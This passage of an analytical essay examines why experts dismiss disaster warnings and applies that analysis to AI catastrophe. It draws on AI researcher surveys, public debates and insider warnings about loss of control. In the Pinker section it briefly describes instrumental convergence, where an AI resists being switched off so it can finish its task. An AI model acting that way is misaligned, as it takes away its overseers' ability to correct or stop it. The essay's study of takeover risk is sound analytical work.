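Reputational herding means staying near the consensus because being wrong alone damages a person's reputation more than being wrong along with others. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, used a mathematical model to show that managers who care about their reputations may copy each other's investments and ignore their own information. The same reasoning applies to forecasters.

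Suppose two economists say in turn whether there will be a banking crisis, and the chance of one is 50 per cent. Each economist is equally likely to be good or bad, and neither knows their own type. A good economist's private evidence is right 80 per cent of the time, and a bad economist's is right half the time. If both are good, they see the same evidence.

The first economist's evidence points to no crisis, and she says so. The second economist's evidence points to a crisis. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, so he still puts the chance of a crisis at 50 per cent. Clients will later judge him by what both economists said and what happened. If they take his statement as honest, this is how likely they will think it that he is good:

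| What the second economist says | If a crisis happens | If no crisis happens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Crisis", disagreeing with the first | 53% | 13% | 33% |
| "No crisis", agreeing with the first | 46% | 65% | 56% |

Disagreeing with another economist hurts an economist's reputation because clients know that two good economists would have agreed, so at least one of them must be bad. If he is wrong alone, his reputation falls to 13 per cent, but if both are wrong, it falls only to 46 per cent, so he hides his evidence and agrees.

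Clients who understand his motives will realise that he would have agreed whatever his evidence was, so they learn nothing from his answer. His reputation stays at 50 per cent, which is better than the 33 per cent he could expect from answering honestly. The public has now heard two experts rule out a crisis, although their combined evidence is evenly balanced. A third and a fourth economist would have the same reason to agree, so four matching opinions could contain no more information than one.

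Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required good forecasters to make some of the same mistakes. In this example, if good economists' evidence were independent, the second economist could expect a reputation of 45 per cent whichever answer he gave, so he would have no reason to lie. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this result depends on a special assumption, here that a crisis and no crisis start out equally likely. If the chance of no crisis starts at 60 per cent, he can expect 48 per cent from agreeing with the first economist and 42 per cent from reporting his own evidence, so he hides it.

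When disasters are rare, even the first economist has a reason to hide her evidence. Suppose a crisis has a 10 per cent chance, and her evidence of a coming crisis raises that to about 17 per cent. No crisis is still much more likely, and she looks best when her prediction comes true, so she predicts no crisis. She would have less reason to hide her evidence if she could answer "17 per cent", though Ottaviani and Sørensen note that forecasters who can shade their answers slightly won't be perfectly honest either.

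People can also copy each other without caring about their reputations. In a model from 1992, investors see what earlier investors chose and sensibly give that more weight than their own limited evidence. Eventually everyone makes the same choice, and their private evidence stays hidden. Security analysts tend to make similar errors, which fits both explanations, but analysts who read the same company reports would make similar errors even without copying each other.

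Rajan described herding among fund managers in 2005, and Summers's reply to him shows that dissent could be unpleasant even for a prominent economist. But herding explains less about the Federal Reserve. Even in closed meetings, its officials showed little awareness of how serious the crisis was, so most of them probably had no strong private doubts to hide.

### Silence in groups

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room through a vent. They varied who else was there:

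| People in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student | 75% |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% |
| Three students | 3 of 8 groups |

If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one would have reported it in 98 per cent of groups. The usual explanation for why fewer groups did is pluralistic ignorance, in which each person hides their own worry and takes other people's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. It resembles the preference falsification in Kuran's theory of revolutions, but does not depend on fear of the police.

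Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to study the risks of AI, applied the experiment to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. He can't remember an alarm that signalled a real fire, yet people leave the building when one rings. He thinks they leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expects no event to make it equally acceptable to worry about artificial general intelligence, so he thinks it is a mistake to wait for one before preparing.

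One reader replied that people respond to fire alarms because they have practised since childhood, which would mean that training matters more than embarrassment. The experiment also complicates Yudkowsky's account, because students who hadn't reported the smoke told Latané and Darley they had decided it wasn't from a fire. Some took it for steam or smog. Other people's calm may therefore have changed what they believed, as well as what they were willing to do.

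*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) reports a companion experiment in which participants couldn't see each other's reactions. Each sat alone and heard over an intercom what sounded like another participant having an epileptic seizure. Of those who thought nobody else was listening, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening. Calm faces couldn't have misled the participants, so Darley and Latané concluded that people feel less responsible when someone else could act.

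Yudkowsky wrote that he had read several replications of the smoke experiment and expected it to hold up, but that psychology's replication problems left some doubt about everything. Peter Fischer and colleagues pooled decades of bystander studies in 2011 and found that people help less when others are present, though the effect was weaker when the emergency was clearly dangerous. Experts usually have to assess a warning while the danger is still unclear, which is when the effect is stronger.

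Asteroid impacts fit Yudkowsky's argument well, since the comet that struck Jupiter in 1994 got Congress's attention even though astronomers learned little from it about the risk to Earth. The early months of Covid-19 fit less well. The WHO declared an international health emergency on 30 January 2020, which is about as close to a fire alarm as public health has, but Britain's governments still failed to use February to prepare.

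The seizure experiment may be a better guide to the 2008 crisis. According to Golub and colleagues, hardly anyone at the Federal Reserve was watching the financial system as a whole before the crisis.

### Scientists' fear of crying wolf

Scientists may also play down a danger because they worry more about exaggerating it than about understating it. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) reviewed comparisons between actual changes in the climate and earlier projections by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Summer Arctic sea ice shrank faster than the models had predicted. Temperatures rose roughly as the IPCC's later reports had projected, though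 its first report, in 1990, had overestimated both warming and sea-level rise.

Brysse and colleagues call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that scientists value restraint and therefore demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Critics can reinforce the habit. In February 1992, after finding high levels of a chlorine compound that destroys ozone, NASA scientists warned that a hole might open in the ozone layer over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was unexpectedly warm, and no hole formed. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said the agency would put out no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". A hole did open over the Arctic in 2011, after an unusually long cold spell.

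The IPCC's 2007 report shows how caution can affect a forecast. The West Antarctic ice sheet could raise sea level by 3 to 6 metres over several centuries or longer, and new observations showed parts of the ice changing much faster than models had predicted. The IPCC had no reliable way to forecast this, so it assumed that the ice would keep flowing at about its current rate. It projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100, with a note explaining what it had left out. Soon afterwards, some individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres. Several IPCC authors told Brysse and colleagues that they had made the best judgement possible at the time.

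The review covers only a few projections, and some of the studies it cites use the same data. Climate models can also underestimate a change because they leave out a process nobody understands yet, which has nothing to do with the scientists' temperament. The best direct evidence of caution comes from an interview with Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole. He suggested that scientists' best guesses about many climate outcomes had been more severe than the IPCC's published ones.

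James Hansen, whose warning about sea level appears in Clarke and Eddy's book, had earlier complained of "scientific reticence" among his colleagues. He may be right about their reticence even if his own forecast proves far too high.

Several dismissals fit this explanation. Fermi thought being conservative meant playing down the chance of a chain reaction. The WHO demanded more proof that Covid-19 was airborne than that it spread by large droplets. The overestimates of swine flu's fatality rate in 2009 affected epidemiologists much as the Arctic ozone warning affected NASA.

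### What happens when a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this claim in medical research. They identified 452 leading scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, typically at about age 61. They compared 3,076 small fields in which these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar fields whose leading scientists were still alive.

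After a scientist died, their former collaborators published about 21 per cent fewer papers in the field than expected from the comparison, while other researchers published 8.6 per cent more. The extra papers came mainly from people who had worked in other fields. They drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that leading scientists used their influence over journals and grants to keep outsiders away. Outsiders seem instead to have been reluctant to challenge them. After a leading scientist died, former collaborators could still discourage newcomers, especially if the collaborators were a close-knit group or controlled funding and publication.

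The study measured who published, not whether anyone changed their mind. It also covered routine medical research rather than the kind of scientific revolution Planck meant. Azoulay and colleagues cite three earlier studies that tested whether established scientists were slower to accept revolutionary ideas and found little evidence that they were.

The nuclear case doesn't fit Planck's remark. Rutherford died in 1937, but the physicists who accepted fission in 1939 were largely the ones who had overlooked it, and some accepted it within a few hours. The theory that large droplets spread most respiratory diseases lasted much longer. Its chief advocate, Charles Chapin, died in 1941, but the WHO still relied on it in 2020. By then it was part of medical training and official guidance, so no single scientist's death could have removed it. But many of the people who overturned it studied aerosols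 rather than hospital infections, which fits the finding that outsiders bring in new ideas.

### Detailed scenarios that seem too likely

Experts can also take a danger too seriously if someone describes it vividly. In July 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. They asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and also suspend relations with the United States. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because relations could also be suspended without an invasion. But the group that read about the invasion gave an average probability more than three times as high.

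The same thing happened with a question about oil, and with one about a flood that Tversky and Kahneman put to 245 Canadian students:

| Event in 1983 | Added cause | Average estimate without the cause | Average estimate with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30 per cent | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
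| Flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Tversky and Kahneman think the added cause makes the event easier to imagine. People then judge how likely the event would be if the cause occurred, and don't lower their estimate enough for the chance that the cause won't occur.

Each participant saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. The experiment also can't show which group's estimate was further from the truth. The forecasters who read only about the suspension of relations may have put its probability too low because they hadn't thought of Poland. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an event is feasible, but they warn against using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

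A disaster described as a single chain of events also tends to seem more likely than one that could happen in many ways. If a disaster requires five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of following the one before, every step sounds likely, but the chance of all five is only 33 per cent. A disaster that could happen in any of 20 unrelated ways, each with a 2 per cent chance, also has a 33 per cent chance of happening, even though each way sounds unlikely. Experts may therefore overestimate dangers that come with a good story and underestimate those that don't.

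The wording of a question also affects people's estimates. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent gave the second group a higher figure. That share fell to 25 per cent when they asked for numbers out of 100 men, and to 11 per cent when they also asked how many of the men were over 55. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that results like these made people look less rational than they are. Jason Collins recounts the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Forecasters who break a scenario into countable cases may avoid some of the error.

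Amalrik forecast the Soviet collapse but also expected a war with China that never came, which shows how added detail can make a prediction less accurate. In 1976, a new swine flu resembled the 1918 virus, which gave American officials a frightening story. They had other reasons to worry, but the story may have made an epidemic seem more likely than it was.

### Comparing the cases

The table gives a rough judgement of how well each cause of dismissal fits the main cases.

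| Case | Penalty for novelty | Reputational herding | Silence in groups | Fear of crying wolf | Slow change of a field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear chain reaction | Strong | Weak | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Asteroid impacts | Some | Some | Strong | Some | Some |
| Financial crisis of 2008 | Weak | Some | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Fall of the Shah | Some | Weak | Weak | Some | Weak |
| Covid-19 in early 2020 | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong | Weak |
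| Airborne spread of Covid-19 | Weak | Some | Weak | Strong | Some |

None of these causes fits Iran well. The analysts had little information and relied on beliefs that only a crisis could disprove, so they might have made the same mistake even if they had been fearless and open to new ideas. Newcomb's argument against flight doesn't need a social explanation either, since he overlooked that a larger machine could fly faster.

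All five causes can also lead experts to reject a false warning. Blackett's scepticism would have discouraged Szilard equally whether he had proposed beryllium, which couldn't sustain a chain reaction, or uranium, which could.

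## How warnings of AI catastrophe are received

AI researchers seem less dismissive of AI catastrophe in surveys, which they answer in private, than the best-known public remarks suggest. Those remarks give the impression that most experts dismiss it, but fear of looking foolish can explain that dismissal only if it is real.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, most recently in 2024, and released the latest results in September 2026. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the 1,580 respondents had presented papers at major AI conferences and that most were academics with no company ties. Over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity or severely and permanently disempower it. About 72 per cent wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

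The typical respondent therefore thought this outcome at least as likely as Fermi thought a chain reaction was in early 1939. Someone who gives that estimate isn't dismissing the risk, but researchers who agree on the number may still disagree about what to do, as Fermi and Rabi did. The question also covers disasters that people would survive, so the number isn't an estimate of extinction risk alone. AI Impacts' *FAQ* acknowledges that it isn't clear which outcomes respondents had in mind.

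The wording of the question affects the answers. In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) gave each of 2,778 researchers one of three versions at random. The median answer was 5 per cent for a disaster caused by "future AI advances", and 10 per cent for one caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made the same mistake about Poland. The third version added a limit of 100 years, and the median was again 5 per cent.

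Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report in the journal version of the study that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents in 2023 gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, depending on the version of the question. The 2024 figure of "over half" may therefore show that concern had grown, or it may depend on which version Alexander was quoting.

Most of the researchers AI Impacts contacts don't reply. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 18,459 working addresses, and about 15 per cent of those researchers took part. The rate in 2024 was probably below 10 per cent, since fewer people responded and AI Impacts mentions tens of thousands who didn't. In the extreme case, if everyone who ignored the 2023 survey would have put the chance of catastrophe below 10 per cent, only 6 to 8 per cent of all the researchers contacted would have put it at 10 per cent or more.

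A bias that large is unlikely. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people quit when they reached the questions about extinction. The best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5 per cent, though they had no cause to promote.

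Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, has a different objection. He declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. He may be right that a question can make a remote possibility seem more serious. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who had months to think, gave much lower figures than AI researchers usually do.

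Surveys of people who choose to attend an event about AI risk are much less informative. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard answered a similar question before the event began. Their median answer was around 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among researchers.

### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Many AI researchers have never studied the arguments for catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about 10 per cent of those he had emailed. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. These are four of them:

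| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
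| "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both of the first two statements, so they evidently thought people exaggerate the danger but researchers should still pay attention to it.

Field also asked how well people knew terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, like avoiding being switched off. Only 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, while 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew the term better were less likely to think that others overstate the risks, with a correlation of −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. The gap was wider on whether people could always turn off a misbehaving system. Among those familiar with "scalable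 oversight" (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15 per cent thought this would always be possible, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments rather than from rejecting them. But people may also learn the terms because they are already worried. People who know the vocabulary of astrology are probably more likely to believe in it, but this doesn't show that teaching sceptics the vocabulary would change their minds. The sample also included a few safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that funded the study. They both know the terms and worry about the risks, so they alone could account for much of a correlation this small.

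In the same survey, Field randomly gave each participant one of four passages to read. One was by Stuart Russell, with a title that alludes to Rutherford's "moonshine", and another was Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future. A news article that didn't mention extinction served as a baseline. Opinions hardly changed with any of the passages. This counts against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the argument. But the evidence is limited, because only 87 people got past this stage, about 20 per passage, and a few minutes of reading can't replace knowledge of a field.

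Some respondents had their own reasons for rejecting what they read. One, who had understood the passage, objected on technical grounds that the writer had extrapolated naively from a set of data points, and that by the same reasoning transistors would eventually become impossibly small. In the much larger AI Impacts survey, people who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar probabilities to people who hadn't, or only somewhat higher ones, so familiarity probably explains a little of the disagreement.

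### Public dismissals before 2026

In 2015, Andrew Ng compared fears about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A year later, the median researcher in the first AI Impacts survey gave a 5 per cent probability to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Ng's remark was therefore a poor guide to his colleagues' views.

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI. In 2023 he told journalists that the idea of AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous". Unlike most people who dismiss a scenario, he has also given a numerical estimate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate of the risk as below 0.01 per cent, the lowest in a range that reaches 99.9 per cent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The figures are not directly comparable,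 because people were estimating different things. The 46 per cent listed for Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI on human feedback, covers every way in which humanity might ruin its future soon after building powerful AI. Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent.

Dylan Matthews had several kinds of objection when he dismissed warnings of AI catastrophe in a 2015 article. He found it suspicious that computer scientists had decided the best way to save the world was more computer science. He also distrusted arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an astronomical number of future lives, since they could justify spending money on almost anything. He later recalled that the absence of joint statements from computer scientists had also reassured him.

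His point about computer scientists' motives was a reasonable warning to donors, but it had no bearing on what AI would do. His objection to tiny probabilities is still sound, but it doesn't apply to someone who thinks the chance is 5 or 10 per cent. The missing joint statement appeared in May 2023, when Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and others signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. The one-sentence statement called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

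### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post of his that was viewed 24 million times, in which he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

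Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent (Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). His claim is much stronger than the typical survey answer, which has no deadline and includes outcomes in which people survive. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the chance of extinction was at least 10 per cent, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

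Hinton and Christiano supported the warning. Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.

About two-thirds of Americans in a poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (16 September 2026). Two days later, Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported a Politico poll in which most people took the danger seriously.

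It isn't clear that Coxon changed many minds. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov poll of 1,770 adults from October 2025, eleven months earlier. In that poll, 53 per cent already thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 per cent thought it likely that people would lose control of it. The September figure is higher, but the September question was easier to agree with, because someone can see a moderate risk of an event and still consider it unlikely.

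In the 2025 poll, 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles finds it strange that people who expect machines to destroy them keep using those machines. Respondents may not have meant their answers very seriously, but their continued use of chatbots is not good evidence of that, because one person giving up a chatbot doesn't make anyone safer.

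*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

### Objections to the people giving the warnings

Several critics replied that talk of extinction serves the AI industry. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argued that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and salvation leads people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while technology executives grow very rich. The science writer Philip Ball also objected to how the industry frames the danger. In 2023, Ng had accused large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to get regulations that would hurt competitors who give their models away.

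Alexander distinguishes three versions of this suspicion. Companies might talk about danger to make their products sound powerful, to draw attention away from present harms, or to persuade governments that only a few large companies can be trusted with AI. He thinks all three are clearly false. He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, as the 2024 survey suggests, and that some people who left the companies gave up a great deal to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and Coxon probably gave up millions.

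Alexander also shows that some executives had the same fears before they had anything to sell. In October 2013 Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, discussed the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, in a conversation with a 62-page transcript. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed then, and Amodei didn't work in the technology industry. In 2017, while at OpenAI, he spoke publicly about the danger of competing organisations neglecting safety. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed that AI laboratories form a coalition and eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise money and win.

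This evidence makes it very unlikely that executives invented the danger as a marketing ploy. It is weaker evidence about how they use the danger now, because someone can sincerely fear AI and also prefer rules that suit his own company. Alexander also claims that insiders are no more likely than outsiders to raise the alarm, but his examples aren't enough to show this, since he names a few prominent people and doesn't compare rates.

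Lennard's complaint could be justified even if the risk of extinction is high, because newspapers and governments have limited attention. But it is an argument about priorities and doesn't help a reader judge how likely a catastrophe is. Sceptics face similar suspicions. In 2023 LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving away its models and had reason to oppose restrictions on doing so. He now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, but these financial interests don't show that he is wrong.

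### Objections to the argument

The psychologist Steven Pinker has given different reasons. In autumn 2026 Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined, saying that debates are confrontational and bad at finding the truth, and instead published an open letter with four arguments.

Pinker argues that people who expect a catastrophe treat intelligence as a single scale of power that runs from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. He says it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment, so thinking faster won't make it all-knowing.

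Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, that his case needs no theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just below the human level. He added that mental abilities tend to go together in humans, rats and other animals, and that the AI models that translate best also tend to be the best at writing poems and forecasting politics. He also reminded Pinker of Pinker's own earlier doubts about how far AI would improve.

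Alexander answers the claim that general improvement makes no sense, but he doesn't fully answer Pinker's point about experiments. An AI system that wanted to build a new weapon, for example, might need months of laboratory work however clever it was, which would give people time to notice. A system could still be dangerous without being all-knowing, as long as it was better than its opponents at the things that matter in a conflict.

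Even if Alexander is right about capability, it doesn't follow that AI would harm anyone. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argued that being good at reaching goals is different from wanting to dominate, which humans evolved to want. He also doubted that engineers brilliant enough to build such a system would be foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. The usual reply to his point about dominance is instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with no desire for power may still resist being switched off if that would stop it from finishing its task. His point about testing depends on competing companies behaving prudently, and Coxon denied that they do.

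Alexander called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable and joked that he would have preferred a duel. Pinker apologised for any offence his posts might have caused but denied attacking anyone personally.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to a television presenter in a piece titled "No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030". He has argued before that killing everyone would be very hard, because people are spread around the world, genetically diverse and resourceful. This is a good objection to predictions of extinction by a particular date, but a weaker one to warnings of a permanent loss of control, which people could survive. Marcus has also campaigned for stricter regulation of AI, so he hasn't dismissed its dangers in general. He may disagree with Hubinger less than the headlines suggest, because someone who puts the chance at slightly over 10 per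 cent by 2036 would also expect people to be alive in 2030.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into conclusions and the premises behind them. The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The researchers then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers, and found that the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of the pairs. The speakers mostly disagreed about what would happen and what would cause it, and seldom about the present state of AI or whether extinction would be bad.

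LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether people can contain the risks of advanced AI. LeCun expects each person to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AI systems, much as a spam filter blocks unwanted email. He argues that new technologies have always led to countermeasures, and that AI advances spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He reasons that such control would require extremely complex software to run without faults for a century or more, with no second chance after a failure.

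LeCun's argument works if early failures are small enough to recover from, because countermeasures usually come after some damage. Yampolskiy may be right that nobody can guarantee safety forever, but this doesn't make catastrophe nearly certain. Nobody can guarantee that an airliner won't crash, yet crashes are very rare. LeCun and Yampolskiy mainly need to settle how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a serious failure. The podcast's guests aren't a random sample of experts, and the language models had to infer unstated premises for about three-quarters of the conclusions, so the study describes public arguments better than private reasoning.

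### Do the older causes of dismissal apply to AI?

Novelty explains the dismissal of AI warnings better for the 2010s than for today. Alan Turing discussed machines taking control in 1951, but many researchers still hardly know the main arguments. The way people present the idea may also put them off. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) wrote that a "sci-fi" tone, with uploaded minds and space travel, makes people take visions of radical AI futures less seriously. He was explaining why he said little about AI's benefits, but descriptions of its dangers often have the same tone.

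Reputational herding could explain why so many researchers put the risk at 5 per cent in private while public figures ridiculed the subject. That explanation is harder to apply now that there are eminent researchers on both sides. Herding can also increase alarm. Hubinger, Nanda and Christiano all spoke within days of Coxon's resignation, and people at the same few companies share friends and information, so their statements are less independent than they seem.

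Coxon's account resembles Kuran's theory of hidden preferences. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible, but express fear in private. The Center for AI Safety said in 2023 that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it had kept its statement short to help them. If people are hiding their fears, each public warning may make the next one easier. But Hinton and Christiano had been warning of catastrophe for years, so September's statements only partly revealed hidden opinions. A sceptic at a company that talks constantly about safety may also prefer to keep quiet.

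A researcher who tones down a 10 per cent estimate of AI catastrophe to seem reasonable shows the same fear of crying wolf that Brysse and colleagues described among climate scientists. Warnings that mention a date carry the opposite danger, because they can look like false alarms once the date passes. Coxon said only that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, so he wouldn't be refuted if 2030 came without a catastrophe, but the public may still remember his warning as a failed prediction like Ehrlich's.

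People keeping quiet in groups helped to mislead Matthews in 2015, but this can't explain much after 2023, because by then the signatories had made their worry public. AI also doesn't fit the idea that a field changes only as its leaders die. Hinton was 75 and Bengio 59 when they began to warn of catastrophe in 2023, and both were criticising the consequences of their own work.

Evidence is mixed on whether people make the opposite mistake of believing in a danger because it makes a good story. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave catastrophe a higher probability when the question named a specific cause, loss of control. But in Field's experiment, Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario was no more persuasive than a dull news article.

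### How AI differs from the older cases

AI has a combination of features that the older cases mostly lack:

| Case | Were leading experts divided? | Did those who warned help to build the thing they feared? | Who had money at stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear chain reaction | Yes | Szilard did | Hardly anyone |
| Financial crisis of 2008 | A few dissented | No | Banks, mostly against the warning |
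| Airborne spread of Covid-19 | Yes, between specialisms | No | Hardly anyone, though masks were scarce |
| AI catastrophe | Yes, within the same specialism | Many do | People on both sides |

Experts are divided over AI catastrophe, which weakens the comparison with past dismissals. Most of the central bankers who heard Rajan's warning disagreed with him. But of the three people who shared the Turing Award for deep learning, Hinton and Bengio now warn of catastrophe and LeCun rejects the warning. A reader has to choose between them, whether or not the earlier dismissals are a reason to distrust experts in general.

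Critics can't easily accuse people who build AI of not understanding it, but they can ask why anyone would build something that might kill everyone. Szilard's case suggests an answer, since he feared atomic bombs but worked towards one because he was more afraid that Germany would build one first. Amodei has worried about a similar race since at least 2017. People can therefore build AI while sincerely fearing it, though each company can also use the race as an excuse to continue.

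AI developers are also self-selected. Someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful has more reason both to join an AI company and to fear the result. Developers' technical knowledge makes their warnings worth hearing, but this selection may make concern more common among them than among equally knowledgeable people elsewhere. The AI Impacts surveys partly correct for this, because most respondents in 2024 were academics.

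Financial motives are harder to interpret than they were before 2008, when nearly everyone who could have stopped risky lending was making money from it. An executive who warns about AI may hope for favorable regulation, or may be putting sales at risk. Resignations are easier to interpret, because people seldom give up millions of dollars for a belief they don't hold. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he means what he wrote, but sincere people can be wrong, as Ehrlich was about famine.

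## Disputed AI predictions that events have tested

People's earlier predictions are a better test of their views on AI than their sincerity. By December 2026, events had settled several of their disagreements about what AI could do and how it would behave.

### Predictions about what AI could do

In 2022 Pinker, Marcus, Scott Alexander and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson debated online at length whether making language models larger would make them more intelligent. Marcus had noticed that OpenAI's early models GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then added another. Alexander predicted that later models would get such questions right, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't.

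| Prediction | Who disagreed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander, 2022: larger models will stop failing simple questions like the one about trophies | Pinker, who had expressed similar doubts since 2019 | GPT-4, released in 2023, could add the trophies |
| Pinker, February 2023: "I doubt it will improve exponentially" | Alexander | On one common measure, improvement has been exponential |
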